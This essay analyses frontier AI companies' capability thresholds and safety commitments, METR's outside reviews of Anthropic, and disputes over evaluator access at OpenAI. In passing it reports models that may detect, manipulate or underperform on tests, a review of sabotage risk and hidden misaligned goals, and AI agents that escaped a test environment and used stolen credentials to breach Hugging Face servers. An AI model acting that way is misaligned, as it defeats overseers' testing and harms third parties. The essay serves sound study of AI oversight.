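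The second condition was harder to judge. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic said in its August assessment that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.97, too close to 2 to settle the question. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November without a decisive result from any test.

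Anthropic can reply that it meant the doubling as a possible early warning, not as the point of disaster, and Mowshowitz quotes the August report to that effect. The company fears AI research that speeds itself up until effective compute grows between 1,000-fold and 10-billion-fold in a year. If normal progress is 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, 1,000-fold growth would be about 3.1 times the normal pace, and 10-billion-fold growth about 10.5 times. Once the pace has doubled, it has to rise by only a little more than half to reach the lower end of that range, which may not take long if the research is speeding itself up.

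Models may also recognise a test or underperform on it, and Anthropic warned in July 2026 that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

### Two lines instead of one

In February 2026, Karnofsky said it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". That line would have had to come early enough to stop companies from imposing significant risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance of success.

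The biology case suggests two lines, with the grey zone between them. A developer reaches the first when it can no longer make a good case that its model is safe enough, and the second when it can convince sceptics that the model is dangerous. Anthropic had reached the first by May 2025, and more than nine months later Karnofsky said the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

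A developer can act at the first threshold without anyone else's agreement if it can afford the safeguards. Anthropic said it had introduced ASL-3 safeguards on its own at a reasonable cost. For such measures, the supporters of margins are largely right, and an unclear test result does limited harm as long as the developer treats doubt as a reason to act.

Their answer works much less well when the necessary safeguard is a long pause, or security that a company can't build without government help. The developer then has to persuade competitors and officials, who can reasonably ask for evidence that the danger is real. Being unable to rule out the danger is a good reason for a company to install a filter, but a weak argument for asking a whole industry to stop. The developer might have to wait for the second line, and the public would bear the risk in the meantime.

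Better evaluations could narrow the gap between the point where a developer can no longer rule out danger and the point where it can show danger. A harder test can let a developer rule out danger for longer, as Anthropic's collection of past research problems did for a while. Stronger evidence of harm can let it show danger sooner. This is easier for hacking, because a tester can show a working exploit to the software's owner, who can check it and fix the flaw. The nearest equivalent in biology is a large laboratory trial with a clearly positive result. The 2025 trial's results were reported about nine months after Claude Opus 4, one of the main models it tested, went on sale, and a positive result might take just as long.

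## Whether high stakes distort the tests

When the evidence about a model is unclear, the company's employees have to interpret it, and a finding of danger can cost the company a great deal. Promoters of if-then commitments expected these stakes to improve the tests. A company that might have to halt its own product has a strong reason to pay for good evaluations, but it also has a reason to prefer evaluations that let it continue.

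The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the general problem in the 1970s. He argued that the more heavily a society relies on a quantitative measure to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the measure, and the more the measure distorts the activity it tracks. This is now called Campbell's law. One of his examples was school testing. Test scores can be a good guide to achievement when teachers aim at general competence, but they lose much of their value once teachers aim at the scores.

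An AI company has more control over its result than a school does, because it usually designs, runs and interprets the test that could stop its product. A teacher also has to work to raise scores, whereas a company that would prefer a low score can get one without falsifying anything, by not spending another month on better tools and prompts.

### Why unclear results leave room for pressure

Staff choose the tasks, the effort put into elicitation and the pass mark, and they decide whether a surprising result needs a second look. Suppose a borderline result can reasonably be analysed in five ways, each with an even chance of clearing the model. If the analyses are independent, at least one will clear it 97 percent of the time. If the evidence of danger is strong and each analysis has only a 2 percent chance of clearing the model, that figure falls to about 10 percent.

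The loss a company expects from a finding also affects how much doubt it will tolerate, even if its estimates are honest. Suppose, on an invented scale, that declaring a model dangerous causes a loss of 1 and that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 10. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, society gains from a declaration when 10*p* > 1, or when *p* is above 10 percent. If the company would bear all of the first loss but only a fifth of the second, it gains only when 2*p* > 1, or when *p* is above 50 percent.

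If a test puts the chance at 2 percent or 90 percent, the decision doesn't depend on which standard is used. The company's interests conflict with the public's when the chance is between 10 and 50 percent, and a model in the grey zone may stay in that range for months.

High stakes did prompt some effort at Anthropic, such as supporting the laboratory trial and adopting ASL-3 safeguards early. But those safeguards were feasible for the company, while its old policy implied a pause at the next thresholds.

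### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

In February 2026 Karnofsky described Anthropic's preparations for those next thresholds, which concerned weapons and automated AI research. Everyone there knew that declaring a model past either one could be extremely damaging, because the company would then have to pause or slow down alone. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he wished it weren't in that position.

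Commercial interest was only part of the problem. Karnofsky also thought a pause by Anthropic alone would do the public little good. Someone who believes that has a sincere reason to hope the test comes out negative, so hiring people who care about safety doesn't remove the pressure to get that result.

His account is valuable because few insiders have described such pressure publicly, and it is unflattering to his employer. But it also supported the policy change he had led, and he was judging his own colleagues' decisions. His account is better evidence of the pressure than of its effects, because people often can't tell how much pressure has changed their judgement.

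### Thresholds that changed as models approached

In February 2026, Anthropic found it difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its entry-level researcher threshold. Later that month, it dropped that threshold in a new policy. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic kept only the higher of its two thresholds for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress. It also stopped promising the "affirmative case" tied to the lower threshold, in which it would have explained how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

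A company trying to avoid an unwelcome finding might do the same. But Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for a year, starting long before Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Anthropic's reasons were that its competitors had not made matching promises and that heavy penalties discouraged it from declaring thresholds crossed. A threshold's defects may also become obvious only when a model gets close to it, so the timing fits both explanations.

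Anthropic narrowed the remaining threshold in July. If it did so to avoid declaring the threshold met, this didn't work for long, because it made that declaration in November.

There is less evidence from other companies. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework. It had earlier rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories, and under the original framework a high rating would have blocked a release. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The removal is weak evidence of distortion, since a medium rating doesn't show that any model was about to reach high. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to move an alert threshold after an alarm, but this doesn't show that the company has done so to avoid a finding.

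### What METR found in Anthropic's staff survey

Outside review is the most obvious remedy, and METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic give some idea of how well it works. The most revealing one concerns the survey of 16 staff that Anthropic used as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher.

METR read the unpublished questions in Anthropic's staff survey and criticised their wording in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had mentioned ASL-4, the next safety level, in the survey's title and told staff in the first line that it would use their answers to help rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance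 at 45 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

Five of the 16 people did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic messaged those five directly and said that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though it had disclosed the five original answers in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one, and expected the company to correct its report.

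METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up with only one side can still bias a result. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4 of 20 people believe a model meets a threshold and 16 do not, and that a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Seven people will then say yes, three of them correctly. If the company checks only those seven, it will correct four mistakes but miss the person who said no by mistake. The new count of three is much closer to the true figure of four than seven was, but the one remaining error makes the model look safer.

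METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for chances below 1 percent. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but largely because of other evidence. This included its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed without this evidence. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have evidence from public use.

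### What METR saw and could publish

The reviews were possible because Anthropic chose to share private material. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, METR read the full text of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. The public version left out five passages, mostly to protect intellectual property. METR thought that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk.

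METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disputed some of the reasoning. It thought a small staff survey would not reliably catch dangerous abilities as they emerged, and it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. It dropped or softened some other objections after receiving private explanations that outsiders cannot check.

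By November, METR had more access than before but could publish less. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to internal data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern for safety as well as for business, but the redactions keep the public from seeing the most important evidence.

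METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, even if they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. An independent reviewer can remove a company's incentive to choose the convenient interpretation, but the evidence may still be unclear.

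Anthropic also kept some control over the process. While METR was reviewing the staff survey, Anthropic could veto publication. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR hoped future agreements would allow only redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted when the report came out that the Trust had not done so. METR examined one section through its own arrangement with Anthropic.

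METR published its criticism of the survey about three months after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and it published its November review nearly four months after the date that Anthropic's report covered. Reviews this late can correct a company's reasoning and may make staff more careful next time, but they can't stop a release that has already happened.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator also needs employees willing to explain what they know. In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely they could do so.

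In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published its findings in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation.

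Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, in person but not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports different accounts from the other two. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

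OpenAI denied this. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

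The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, and an employee who works with outside evaluators can still break the rules. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff may become more cautious with evaluators, particularly if OpenAI doesn't explain which conduct it considered a violation. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors could see.

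OpenAI continued to use outside evaluators. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them access like that of an employee, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations whose staff would work as "embedded assessors", with access to some internal models, training processes and employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes narrower access than Altman promised. One assessor, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it and isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff at all and that none could read the company's internal messages.

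OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It will redact confidential information before they publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. He nevertheless concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

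These limits matter for capability tests because a final score doesn't show which tests staff considered and rejected, or whether anyone thought the model could do better with another week's work. Employees may know these things, and may mention them in a conversation that OpenAI hasn't arranged.

### Publishing reasons and lowering penalties

Companies can also make it harder for their own staff to reach a convenient conclusion. After Anthropic published its reasons for believing it met the ASL-3 standard, Karnofsky noticed that people who wanted to change a safeguard often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This discouraged changes that increased risk, but did not forbid them. Publication works less well when outsiders can't see the underlying evidence. Readers of Anthropic's February report, for example, could not have known that one of the negative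 survey answers was missing.

Karnofsky preferred to lower the penalty for reaching certain conclusions, because he expected the company to find it easier to write an honest risk report if the consequences it had set itself were not excessive. Anthropic's November declaration about automated research fits this view, since it came after crossing the threshold for it no longer implied a pause.

That is only one case, and the research had also sped up. A low penalty can also create the opposite bias, giving a company a reason to exaggerate a capability if declaring it would impress investors. Anthropic made its declaration in a financial filing, and investors may be pleased to learn that a company's AI is accelerating the company's research.

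After removing the pause, Anthropic still promises to delay if it clearly has a large enough lead at the automated-research threshold, so it now benefits from concluding that its competitors are close behind. The pressure that once affected judgements about its own models could affect judgements about other companies' models.

A commitment with weak consequences may produce honest warnings but little protection. Suppose a pause would prevent 90 percent of the harm from a dangerous model, but the company is so reluctant to pause that it recognises only 30 percent of dangerous models. The commitment would then prevent 27 percent of the total harm. Milder safeguards that prevent only 50 percent of the harm from each model would still prevent more, 40 percent of the total, if the company recognised 80 percent of dangerous models.

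These figures are invented, and the answer depends on them. If the company still recognised 60 percent of dangerous models under the threat of a pause, the stricter commitment would prevent 54 percent of the harm and would clearly be better. The two commitments would prevent equal harm at a recognition rate of about 44 percent. Nobody has measured how much a threatened pause lowers that rate. Karnofsky's account suggests that the effect could be large, but he also believed that Anthropic's decisions had been reasonable, and METR agreed with the company's overall conclusions about Claude Opus 4.6.

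A regulator could keep the heavy penalty and have someone other than the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The regulator would need to see results before a release, question staff without the company's permission and publish its conclusions without a company veto. METR did not have all of these powers at Anthropic in 2026, and OpenAI's new assessors do not have all of them either. Until someone outside the company has them, a company facing a pause will have a large influence over the evidence that could trigger it.
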